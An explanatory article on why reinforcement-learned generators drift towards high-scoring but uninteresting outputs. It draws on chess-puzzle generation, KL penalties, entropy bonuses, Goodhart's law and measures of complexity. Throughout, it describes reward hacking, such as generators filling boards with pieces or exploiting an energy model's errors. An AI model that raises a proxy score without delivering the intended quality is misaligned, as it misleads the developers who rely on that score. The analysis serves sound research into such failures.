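# Reinforcement-learned generators that score well but produce outputs people find uninteresting

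## Generators, automatic scores and out-of-distribution outputs

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to produce chess puzzles, then used reinforcement learning to raise a score that a program computed for each one. In some runs the network began filling the board with pieces, and the researchers judged the results to be of little interest to chess players.

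A generator is a model that produces whole objects, such as chess positions, molecules, images or texts, by sampling from a probability distribution it has learned. Researchers usually begin by training the generator to imitate examples, then use reinforcement learning to make its high-scoring outputs more frequent. This sometimes leads to out-of-distribution outputs, which are very improbable given the examples. Some of these score well even though experts find them dull, contrived or useless.

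### Learning from examples

Chess makes the process easy to follow because a position fits on one line of text. Feng and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote each position in a standard chess notation and turned it into a string of 77 tokens (symbols) from a vocabulary of 31. Their examples were about 4.4 million puzzles from Lichess, a free chess site that extracts puzzles from its users' games. During training the network receives the start of a string and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network's weights so that the token that did come next becomes a little more probable. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole position x with T tokens:

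P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | all earlier tokens)

Lambert's (2025) textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the same formula for text. The aim is to make the examples as probable as possible by minimising the negative logarithm of P(x), averaged over the examples.

To produce a new position, the program builds a string one token at a time, drawing each token at random from the learned probabilities given the tokens before it. Other designs, such as diffusion models, start from noise or a masked string and turn it into a complete object over many steps. These designs also define a probability distribution over whole objects.

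The chess generator imitated its examples fairly well. Feng and colleagues sampled a million positions from it, and 99% were legal. But only 0.22% passed the researchers' two tests for a good puzzle, compared with 2.1% of the Lichess puzzles themselves. This gap is the reason to go on to reinforcement learning. The generator that has learned from data but has not yet undergone reinforcement learning is the reference model. Imitation is hard to skip, because when the same researchers applied reinforcement learning to a network with random weights, it never produced a valid position.

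### Learning from a score

In each round of reinforcement learning, the generator samples a batch of outputs, a program scores each of them, and an update to the weights makes the better ones more probable. In the chess work, a position scored 1 if it had a single clearly best move and a solution that a chess engine finds only after a deep search. Other legal positions scored 0 and illegal ones scored −2. The program scores only complete positions, not individual tokens.

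The usual update is a policy gradient, where "policy" means the generator's probability distribution. For each sampled output, it computes the weight change that would raise the output's log-probability and multiplies that change by the output's score minus a baseline. If four positions score 1, 0, 0 and −2 and the baseline is their average, −0.25, the multipliers are 1.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −1.75. The good puzzle becomes more probable and the illegal position less probable. The two legal non-puzzles also become slightly more probable, because the illegal position's score pulls the average below 0.

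Two versions of this update are common in the literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far one round of updates can move the probabilities. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each output with others from the same group of samples, so it doesn't need a "critic", a second network that estimates expected scores. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) traces GRPO to the DeepSeekMath paper, which used it to reduce the resources needed for training. Feng and colleagues used a form of PPO that also had no critic.

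The basic update does not use the examples, so a strange board in the batch that scores 1 gets the same multiplier as an ordinary board with that score.

### Why use an automatic score at all

Human judgement is too slow and costly to use in this loop. A companion paper, *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025), describes generating about 4 million positions, ranking them with a program, and reviewing only the top 50 for each chess theme by hand. At a minute per position, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 33 years to review them all. Human preferences are also noisy and hard to observe, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

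Researchers train on a proxy score, an automatically computed number that stands in for the quality people want. They can then check the results against a gold measure, which is harder to obtain or more trustworthy and is not used in training, such as expert ratings or a detailed physical calculation. For the chess puzzles, eight strong players rated 40 positions. When inspection turns up a bad kind of output, researchers can also add a guard, a rule that withholds reward from that kind, though it covers only failures someone has already noticed. Feng and colleagues set the reward to zero whenever a board had more of any piece than a game starts with.

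The worry about proxies is older than machine learning. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997, when writing about audits of universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

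Machine learning researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the proxy score without raising the quality it stands for. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) cites uses of the idea from 2010 and 2016. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as its first formal definition. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and they prove that, over all randomised policies, this holds only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. This standard is very strict, and a proxy that fails it won't necessarily cause a given training run to go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* gives a definition closer to what happens with generators. It defines a proxy as a score that correlates with true quality on the outputs of some starting policy, and hacking as optimisation that breaks the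 correlation and leaves true quality lower than it was at the start. A score can therefore seem sound on the starting policy's outputs and fail later.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities describe what reinforcement learning does to a generator's probabilities. Entropy is the average unpredictability of its choices:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits. A choice between two outcomes at 50% each has an entropy of 1 bit. At 90% and 10% the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 100% and 0% it is zero. Entropy can be higher when there are more options, so a token drawn with equal probability from the chess vocabulary of 31 would have 4.95 bits. Feng and colleagues calculated the entropy of a whole position by averaging over its tokens.

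Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution P has moved from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P is the generator during reinforcement learning and Q is the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and it grows quickly when P often produces things that Q almost never does. Take a reference model with only two possible outputs, a familiar one at 99% and a strange one at 1%. Its own entropy is 0.08 bits. Reinforcement learning could change it in several ways:

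| Generator after reinforcement learning | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from the reference model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the familiar output | 0 | 0.01 |
| Half familiar, half strange | 1 | 2.33 |
| Always the strange output | 0 | 6.64 |

The top and bottom rows have the same entropy and very different KL divergences, so neither number can stand in for the other.

Researchers build both into the training objective, which becomes:

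average score + α × entropy − β × KL divergence

The term with α is the entropy bonus, which adds to the objective when the generator's choices are unpredictable. The term with β is the KL penalty, which subtracts from it as the generator diverges from the reference model. Lambert describes the trade-off in β: a larger value keeps the model near its starting point, while a smaller one leaves more room to pursue the score. (With the KL penalty alone, the best possible generator has an exact formula, which reweights the reference model's probabilities by the score.)

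The KL penalty and the entropy bonus overlap. Expanding the logarithm splits the KL divergence into minus the entropy of P, plus a term that grows as P produces outputs that are less probable under Q. A KL penalty therefore includes an entropy bonus and also discourages outputs that are improbable under Q. A plain entropy bonus lacks the second term, so unpredictable nonsense increases it as much as unpredictable good work does.

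The coefficient α is hard to set. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, note that a small coefficient has no effect while a large one makes entropy shoot up. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that entropy in language models collapsed under plain GRPO and "exploded" once the objective included an entropy term. One workaround is to adjust α during training. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) does this for an image generator, raising the coefficient when entropy falls below a target and lowering it when entropy rises above the target.

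### Three different failures

People often run together three things that can go wrong with a generator's outputs.

Entropy collapse, the narrowing of the generator to one or a few outputs that score well, also happens outside chess. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) addresses it in image generators (a Dirac delta is a distribution with all its probability at a single point). Jin and colleagues studied it in a language model trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. Entropy fell rapidly, and accuracy on a competition test rose early and then levelled off. In a second run, an adjustable entropy bonus held entropy near its starting value, and final accuracy was higher. So, at least on that test, the model could improve its answers without collapsing.

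A generator drifts out of distribution when it moves towards outputs that the reference model would hardly ever produce. Any particular chess position is improbable, so the test is whether an output is far less probable than the examples typically are. Wang and colleagues explain that drift matters for learned scores because strong optimisation pushes a generator towards kinds of output that were rare in the data the score was learned from, where the score tends to follow superficial features instead of quality.

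In the remaining kind of failure, a generator produces varied, realistic outputs that nobody much enjoys. Its training examples may have the same problem. The eight players in the chess study rated ten Lichess puzzles at 2.53 out of 3 for realism but only 1.49 for fun and 1.70 for creativity. Ten puzzles from chess books scored 2.74 for realism, 2.22 for fun and 2.39 for creativity. The Lichess puzzles had all passed both automatic tests and were chosen for high counter-intuitiveness scores within each theme. Ten puzzles per source is a small sample, but the gap in fun is much wider than the gap in realism.

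The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can do nothing for another or make it worse. An entropy bonus counteracts collapse but can encourage drift. A KL penalty restrains drift, but it also keeps the generator close to its examples, even if they are dull.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as uninteresting

Veeriah and colleagues sent three chess experts a booklet of selected puzzles from their generators, and the experts liked some familiar positions and some unfamiliar ones. The grandmaster Jonathan Levitt picked out a puzzle that could easily have come from a real game and requires White to find a precise sequence of moves. Another grandmaster, Matthew Sadler, chose one in which a pawn becomes a knight instead of the usual queen and threatens a smothered mate, where the king's own pieces block its escape. He had not seen that combination before.

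| | Interesting | Uninteresting |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Levitt's game-like position with a precise winning sequence | Realistic Lichess puzzles that players rated low for fun |
| **Unfamiliar** | Sadler's new knight promotion with a smothered mate | Boards crowded with pieces |

The booklet puzzles are placed in their rows based on the experts' remarks, which are a looser test than probability under the reference model. A position can be new to a grandmaster even if the network assigns a fairly ordinary probability to each of its tokens.

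The two properties are also related. Sadler prefers positions that could arise from sensible play and loses interest when one side's pieces are plainly misplaced. He found even the puzzle he praised slightly unnatural, so for a judge like him, strangeness counts against a position but doesn't rule it out. Feng and colleagues grant that experts generally favour realistic positions, but argue that inventing entirely new kinds of puzzle requires departing from known and realistic configurations. A strong KL penalty would suppress the whole bottom row of the table, including any new ideas there, and keep the dull puzzles in the top row.

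## Theory: why maximising a score moves a generator away from its data

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the generator that perfect training would reach has an exact formula in terms of the reference model, the score and the penalty coefficient. This formula can be used to calculate how often that generator produces outputs that would almost never appear in the data. Below, π₀(x) is the probability of an output x under the reference model and r(x) is its score. Logarithms are natural, so KL divergence is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

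### The best generator under a KL penalty

The quantity to maximise is the average score minus β times the KL divergence:

J(P) = Σ P(x) r(x) − β Σ P(x) log [P(x) / π₀(x)]

*DreOPD* (2026), a paper on training flow-matching generators, solves this in a few lines. Since r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), the two sums merge into one:

J(P) = −β Σ P(x) log [P(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

The numbers π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) don't generally add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

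P*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Written in terms of P*, the objective becomes

J(P) = β log Z − β D(P‖P*)

The term with Z doesn't depend on the generator. The divergence D is never negative and is zero only when P and P* agree, so P* is the best generator. This proof assumes a bounded score. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) reaches the same result for any score that keeps Z and the averages involved finite, which some scores with rare but enormous values don't.

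GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the gradient of J points in the direction that shrinks D(P‖P*). Training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to matching a fixed target, P*, which the score, the reference model and β together define.

Comparing two outputs x and y removes Z:

P*(x) / P*(y) = [π₀(x) / π₀(y)] × exp([r(x) − r(y)] / β)

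The reference model enters as a plain ratio and the score as an exponential, so a modest advantage in score can make up for an enormous disadvantage in probability. If x is a million times less probable than y under the reference model but scores 1 higher, the two become equally probable at β = 0.072. If x is a billion billion times less probable, they become equally probable at β = 0.024, which is smaller by only a factor of three.

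### Three kinds of output

Take a reference model that produces ordinary outputs 98% of the time, good ones 1.999% of the time and freaks 0.001% of the time. Ordinary outputs score 0 and good ones score 1. Freaks score 2, but this is a mistake in the score, and they are worthless. The formula gives these shares:

| β | Ordinary | Good | Freak | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
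| Reference model | 98% | 2.0% | 0.001% | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 94.7% | 5.3% | 0.007% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 23.5% | 71.2% | 5.3% | 0.82 | 2.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 8.3% | 91.7% | 1.92 | 10.59 |
| 0.05 | almost 0 | 0.0004% | almost 100% | 2.00 | 11.51 |

As β shrinks, the average score keeps rising, even after the share of good outputs peaks at about 76% (near β = 0.17) and starts to fall.

Calculus shows why the two part company. Let s = 1/β, which measures how strongly the score shapes the result. Differentiating the formula for P* gives

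d(average score)/ds = variance of the score

d(average quality)/ds = covariance of quality and score

where both right-hand sides refer to the outputs of P* at that value of β. A variance can't be negative, so the average score never falls as β shrinks. Quality rises only while it goes together with the score among the outputs that the generator is producing at that point. Say a good output has quality 1 and any other has quality 0. On the reference model's outputs, the correlation between quality and score is then 0.999. It reaches zero at the peak, and at β = 0.1 it is −0.995, because by then nearly every output is either good with a score of 1 or a freak with a score of 2.

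A researcher who tested this score on the reference model's outputs would find it almost perfect, and would need around 100,000 samples to expect one freak. *Correlated Proxies* defines this as hacking only if quality falls below its original 2%, which happens when β is below 0.087. The generator at β = 0.1 therefore doesn't meet the definition, although more than nine in ten of its outputs are freaks.

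The example depends on freaks scoring higher than good outputs. Under a pass-or-fail score like the one for chess puzzles, a freak and a good output can both score 1. The exponential in the ratio then equals 1, so the ratio stays at the reference model's 1,999 good outputs for every freak, at any β. As β approaches zero, the best generator becomes the reference model with the failures removed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this filtered model the natural target for such scores. So a pass-or-fail score with a KL penalty, at its optimum, doesn't make strange passing boards more common relative to ordinary passing boards, but adding an entropy bonus can.

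### What an entropy bonus adds

Adding α times the entropy to the objective changes the optimum. The KL penalty already includes an entropy term, so the two combine with a coefficient of α + β, while log π₀(x) keeps the coefficient β. The same steps as before then lead to

P*(x) ∝ π₀(x)^(β/(α+β)) × exp(r(x)/(α+β))

where ∝ means "proportional to". *FERPO* (2026) starts from the same combination of terms, although its KL penalty measures distance from the policy that collected the latest data. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) has a more general version with penalties towards two different models, each raised to its own power. If one of those models is uniform, its penalty is an entropy bonus and the formula above follows.

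The power β/(α+β) is less than 1, so raising probabilities to it flattens them. If a freak and a good output both score 1, as before, good outputs outnumber freaks 1,999 to 1 with no bonus. When α equals β, the power is one half and the ratio falls to about 45 to 1. When α is nine times β, the power is one tenth and the ratio is about 2 to 1. The score and β are the same in each case, but a larger bonus reduces the reference model's influence.

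This treats each kind of output as a single object. In practice there may be vastly more freaks than good outputs, and entropy depends on how many there are. Suppose N equally probable outputs share a total probability p under the reference model. Raising each to the new power and adding them up gives

N × (p/N)^(β/(α+β)) = p^(β/(α+β)) × N^(α/(α+β))

Kinds of output with more members therefore gain a larger factor. When α equals β and there are a million freaks for every good output, the factor is 1,000 in favour of freaks. This changes the ratio from 45 to 1 in favour of good outputs to about 22 to 1 in favour of freaks.

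With no KL penalty, β is zero and the reference model's factor becomes 1 for every output. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r(x)/α), which doesn't depend on the data. Outputs with equal scores are equally likely, so among them the generator most often produces whichever kind is most numerous.

Chess gives an idea of the result. Each of the 64 squares can hold one of 13 symbols: empty, or one of the six kinds of piece in either colour. If every filling is equally likely, a square has a piece on it 12 times out of 13, and the average board holds about 59 pieces. A game starts with 32 and never has more. Only about one filling in three billion billion has 32 pieces or fewer. Suppose the score were 1 for all of those and 0 for the rest. Boards with a normal number of pieces would still make up less than half the output unless α were below about 0.024, taking entropy over the whole board.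 (Averaging entropy over the tokens, as Feng and colleagues did, raises that threshold in proportion to the length of the string.)

This is an idealisation. Real training stops well short of the optimum and can learn only from boards that the generator samples, so it moves away from the reference model gradually. The chess score also penalises illegal boards, and nearly all random fillings are illegal, since only about 1 in 1,300 has exactly one king on each side. But boards with one king each and the other squares filled at random still average 58 pieces. A flat limit of 32 pieces would cap the crowding without removing the tendency towards it, since 92% of the permitted fillings would have exactly 32.

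Such a pull would produce crowded boards like those Feng and colleagues saw in some runs. Whether it caused them depends on which coefficients those runs used, which can't be worked out by arithmetic.

### Which form of Goodhart's law applies

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, credits Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) with distinguishing at least four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Two of them, the regressional and the extremal, imply different outcomes for a generator.

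Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will tend to be good, but not as good as their height suggests, because other traits matter too. Expecting less from extreme scores can correct for this.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out a case that resembles this. They write the score as quality plus an error, give both a normal distribution, and look at outputs that score above a threshold m. If quality and error are independent, with variances a and b and a larger than b, the average quality of those outputs approaches

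a/(a+b) × m

as m grows. With twice as much variance in quality as in error, quality is about two-thirds of what the threshold suggests, and it still rises without limit. The correlation between score and quality among the selected outputs meanwhile shrinks to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. It means that a score can stop distinguishing between the best outputs without selection on it doing any harm.

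In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range where score correlates with quality, into a region where the two are related differently. *Embedded Agency* notes that this is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp and typical outputs show no sign of it.

The three-output example fits extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart predicts that quality will fall short of what the score suggests but continue to rise, while in the example quality collapses because of a kind of output that was very rare when the score looked reliable. The drift that Wang and colleagues describe is also extremal, though it concerns scores learned from examples. A chess engine's verdict on a puzzle is not learned from such examples, but people chose it as a measure of puzzles because of how it behaves on familiar kinds of positions, and a board with 59 pieces is very different from those.

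A causal form may also contribute, in which a proxy depends on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Increasing that feature then doesn't improve quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured true quality against KL divergence in language models, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative. In chess, difficulty could likewise accompany interest without producing it.

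### When a KL penalty cannot limit the damage

A KL penalty is meant to keep the generator where the score is trustworthy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true quality plus an error, and finds that whether the penalty can do this depends on how often very large errors occur.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. For example, a reference model whose chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ has a heavy-tailed score distribution. Modifying it so that 1% of its outputs score above 1,000 raises the average score by at least about 10. The KL divergence is approximately the share of changed outputs multiplied by the logarithm of how many times more frequent they have become. The table compares this with a light tail, where the chance of scoring above t is exp(−t).

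| Change to the generator | Gain in average score | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of outputs score above 1,000 | at least about 10 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% of outputs score above 10,000 | at least about 10 | 0.02 | 10.0 |

When scores are heavy-tailed, making the high-scoring outliers rarer and more extreme keeps the gain in average score while reducing the divergence almost to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, for any target average score and any permitted divergence above zero. They extend the proof to generators that build a string token by token and receive a score only for the finished string, as the chess generator does. If true quality is light-tailed, a generator with almost no divergence can't have much better quality than the reference model. A generator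 can therefore have an enormous score, almost no KL divergence and no improvement in quality, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. In these cases the total Z is infinite and the formula for the best generator no longer applies.

The result shows that such generators exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which could allow quality to grow too. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the divergence at a fixed value. Once the score is large, they argue, training can raise it further by making the freak outputs more extreme, and offset this by lowering the quality of all the others.

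They also prove a reassuring counterpart. If quality and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then the average quality of the best generator grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is the weak point. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a standard normal distribution and the score has a wide, normally distributed error for outputs of middling quality (between −1 and 1) and no error for the others. The error averages zero at every level of quality and its tail is light. But extreme scores now come almost entirely from the middling outputs, so selecting for them can't push average quality above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It works out at 1, which doesn't affect the argument.)

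The error in the three-output example isn't independent either, because only worthless outputs have any. The scores there are also bounded, which rules out the heavy-tailed result, yet quality still collapses once β is small enough. With a bounded score, such as the chess score, changes in frequency add a non-negligible amount to the KL divergence, but the resulting penalty may be too small to prevent them.

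Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scores have heavy tails, using two reward models (networks trained to predict human ratings of text). They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and with the larger one they also scored 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with high scores. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They did not search all possible strings, so they could have missed a few extreme scores.

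Unbounded scores also cause problems outside text generation. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) trained with a KL penalty, but an early version of their score had no limit on its reward for stability. The generator began producing compositions that the energy model wrongly predicted to be extraordinarily stable.

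El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and prove that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi then drop the assumption that error and quality are independent. In one of their examples, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where quality is low. Average quality across all outputs is 1, but with one choice of parameters it falls to about 1/m² among outputs scoring above m, or about 0.01 when m is 10. Lighter tails within this family make quality fall faster, so a lighter tail isn't always safer when error and quality are dependent.

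### Whether the penalty itself leads to collapse

A KL penalty may fail to prevent drift. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that it also doesn't prevent entropy collapse, and that perfect training under common settings often leads directly to collapse.

A KL penalty can keep an output's probability above zero but still negligible. At β = 0.05 in the three-output example, good outputs keep a share of 0.0004%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every output some probability if the reference model does. The proof is correct, but it allows probabilities this small. GX-Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting a generator as diverse only if all high-scoring outputs have high probability.

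Their argument uses the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs. If the outputs are equally probable under the reference model and their scores differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting for language models, the better one becomes exp(100), or more than 10⁴³, times more probable. An entropy bonus used alone has the same effect because it puts the score through the same exponential. If the scores are equal, the ratio stays the same as in the reference model at any β, so weakening the penalty doesn't make a rare answer more probable relative to a common one that is equally good. If the outputs differ in both score and reference probability, they are equally probable at only one value of β, with one output more probable below it and the other above it. In the three-output example, that value is 0.13 for good outputs and freaks.

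GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-score case by asking a language model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarding both answers equally. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the reference model already preferred. The formula only partly explains this, because at the optimum the original ratio should survive and a run should never end on the answer that was initially less likely.

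The learning process is a better explanation for those runs. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses an idealised model with no KL penalty and no entropy bonus, in which every correct answer earns the same reward. Any mixture of correct answers therefore earns the same expected reward. But the expected updates shift probability towards whichever correct answer starts out most probable, until the model produces only that answer. In a real run, random variation could make a different answer the most probable early on.

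Other researchers blame the direction of the divergence. Training minimises the reverse KL divergence, D(P‖P*), which averages over the generator's own outputs and so gives little penalty when the generator ignores part of the target. The forward divergence, D(P*‖P), averages over the target's outputs and penalises such gaps heavily. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2026) attributes the loss of diversity in reasoning models to the reverse form. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* does the same for cases of misspecification, where the family of models doesn't contain the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls the forward form ideal but intractable, and approximates it within each group of sampled outputs.

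The disagreement is partly about how flexible a network is. If it can match P* exactly, both divergences are zero at P*, so the direction doesn't affect the final result. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse this case. If the network can't match P*, the direction determines what the generator leaves out. Large networks are flexible, but finite training may still leave them some distance from P*, so both accounts can be right about different runs.

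Reversing the penalty towards the reference model doesn't preserve diversity. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that with a forward penalty, all strategies other than the top-scoring one have a combined share of at most β divided by the gap in score. With β = 0.01 and a gap of 0.5, that limit is 2%.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a result in favour of the KL penalty, for training with a checker that sometimes marks answers wrongly. Without the penalty, the share of bad answers goes to 0 or 1, depending on how accurate the checker is. With any positive penalty, the share settles at a single stable value in between, and a strong penalty keeps that value near the reference model's share. The penalty helps protect against an unreliable checker, although the stable share of bad answers may still be high.

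GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of every output that scores above a threshold according to how improbable the output is under the reference model, so that all these outputs are equally probable at the optimum. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs learned to give both answers about equally often. In one drug-design task, MARA found an average of 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard algorithm, but a broader measure of structural variety fell from 67 to 59.

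MARA treats every output that passes the threshold as good. In the three-output example with a threshold of 1, it would raise the share of freaks at β = 0.2 from 5% to 43%, because they pass and are rare. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests another remedy, dividing each reward by the outcome's probability so that the outcomes' shares become proportional to their rewards. Without a KL penalty, that would make a third of the outputs good and two-thirds freaks.

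## Theory and experiment: why entropy, novelty and difficulty do not measure interest

Strong optimisation finds whatever a score ranks highest, even if it almost never appears in the data. One way to check a score before training is therefore to work out which object would maximise it. Nobody has a formula for interest, so researchers use quantities that tend to accompany it in familiar material, such as entropy, surprise, novelty and difficulty. Interesting things are seldom completely predictable, familiar or easy, but all four quantities can also be very high for objects that hardly anyone would find interesting. Plain noise, for example, has very high entropy, surprise and novelty.

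### Entropy and complexity

A chess generator reaches the highest possible entropy, 64 × log₂ 13 or about 237 bits per board, by choosing the contents of each square uniformly at random, which produces boards with an average of 59 pieces.

Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, but people judge single objects. The nearest equivalent for a single object is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A short loop can print a million ones, but a program that prints the results of a million coin flips has to contain the whole sequence, because there is no pattern to exploit. Random strings therefore rank highest on this measure too.

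*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) argues that a measure of interest should be low for simple objects and for random ones, and high only for objects that are neither. Its example is cream mixing into coffee. Separate layers and an even mixture are both easy to describe, but the half-mixed state between them is not. Entropy doesn't follow this pattern, because it rises until the liquids are fully mixed.

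They simulated the cup as a square grid, with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step the program swapped a cream cell with a neighbouring coffee cell. To estimate entropy, they compressed the grid with gzip, a file compression program, and recorded the file size. To estimate what they call apparent complexity, they blurred the grid before compressing it, averaging each cell with its neighbours and sorting the averages into three bands (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream). The full grid's file size kept rising, while the blurred grid's rose and then fell. On a grid with sides of n cells, peak entropy grew in proportion to n² and peak complexity only in proportion to n, so in a large cup nearly all the information is noise.

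The measure was also flawed, because it counted some of the noise it was designed to ignore. In a second version of the model, any number of cream particles could share a cell and each moved independently. Apparent complexity rose and fell there too, although Aaronson and colleagues prove that it never becomes large in such a system. They point out that the bands can create complexity. Where a smooth gradient crosses the border between two bands, tiny random fluctuations push cells to one side or the other, and the resulting speckle compresses badly. They then used seven bands and let each cell move by one band if that made the file smaller.

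A harder problem is that someone has to choose the blur, and so decide which details are incidental. Aaronson and colleagues defend their choice on the physical grounds that particles interact with their neighbours and people see large features more easily than small ones. These grounds don't apply to chess, where moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a draw, and averaging over neighbouring squares would hide the change.

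Other measures don't require choosing a blur. Logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, is roughly the time that the shortest program for an object takes to run. (The usual definition also allows programs a few bits longer, so that tiny differences in length don't change the answer.) A million ones have little depth because a short program prints them quickly, and so do a million coin flips, because their program just copies them out. A deep object has a short description but takes a long time to compute. A table of the best move in every chess endgame with a few pieces is probably deep, since the rules fit in a short program but working through the positions takes a lot of computing.

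Aaronson and colleagues object to logical depth because they know of no efficient way to estimate it, and because short, fast programs can produce very intricate patterns, so visible complexity doesn't require a long running time. A long running time also doesn't guarantee that the output is interesting. For example, a short program could encrypt a number a billion times before printing each line of a long list. If there is no shortcut, the list is very deep, but it looks like coin flips to a reader without the program.

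The sophistication of an object, an idea that goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest description of a set in which the object is a typical member. For a string of coin flips, the set is "all strings of this length", which takes very few bits to describe. Sophistication separates pattern from noise without blurring the object first, but Aaronson and colleagues show that the output of any short program with random choices almost certainly has low sophistication. The coffee cup simulation is such a program, so its output would score low even when the coffee is half mixed.

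The remaining measure they discuss, light-cone complexity, is the amount of information that the past around a point gives about its future. It is low when little happens and when everything is random. But if a fully mixed cup changes by only one particle per step, its past and future are almost the same noise. Each then gives a lot of information about the other, so the measure stays high even though nothing interesting is happening.

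### What a limited observer can learn

Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication set no limit on computing time, so a pattern counts even if no real observer could find it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the time. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T, and pick the program P that minimises

length of P + average of log₂ [1 / P(X)]

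The left-hand term is the number of bits needed to write down the program, and the other is the number needed to specify the data once the program is known. For the program that minimizes the sum of the two, Finzi and colleagues call the first term the epiplexity of the data and the second its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract.

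Uniform noise has very high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives every string the same probability. A simple repeated pattern has little of either. The definition also handles the encrypted list, since Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a cryptographically secure random number generator has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer with realistic computing time, even though a short program produces it.

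Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers train neural networks on the data and estimate epiplexity from the training curve. A simple version subtracts the final prediction error from the error on each training batch and adds up the differences. Suppose the error starts at 1 bit per symbol. On noise it stays at 1, so the total is 0. On a repeated pattern it drops to 0 after one batch, so the total is 1. On richer data it might fall by 0.1 per batch until it settles at 0.5, which gives 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.5. Multiplying by the number of symbols in a batch converts these totals to bits. The network has learned the most from the richer data, even though its final error there is between those for the repeated pattern and noise.

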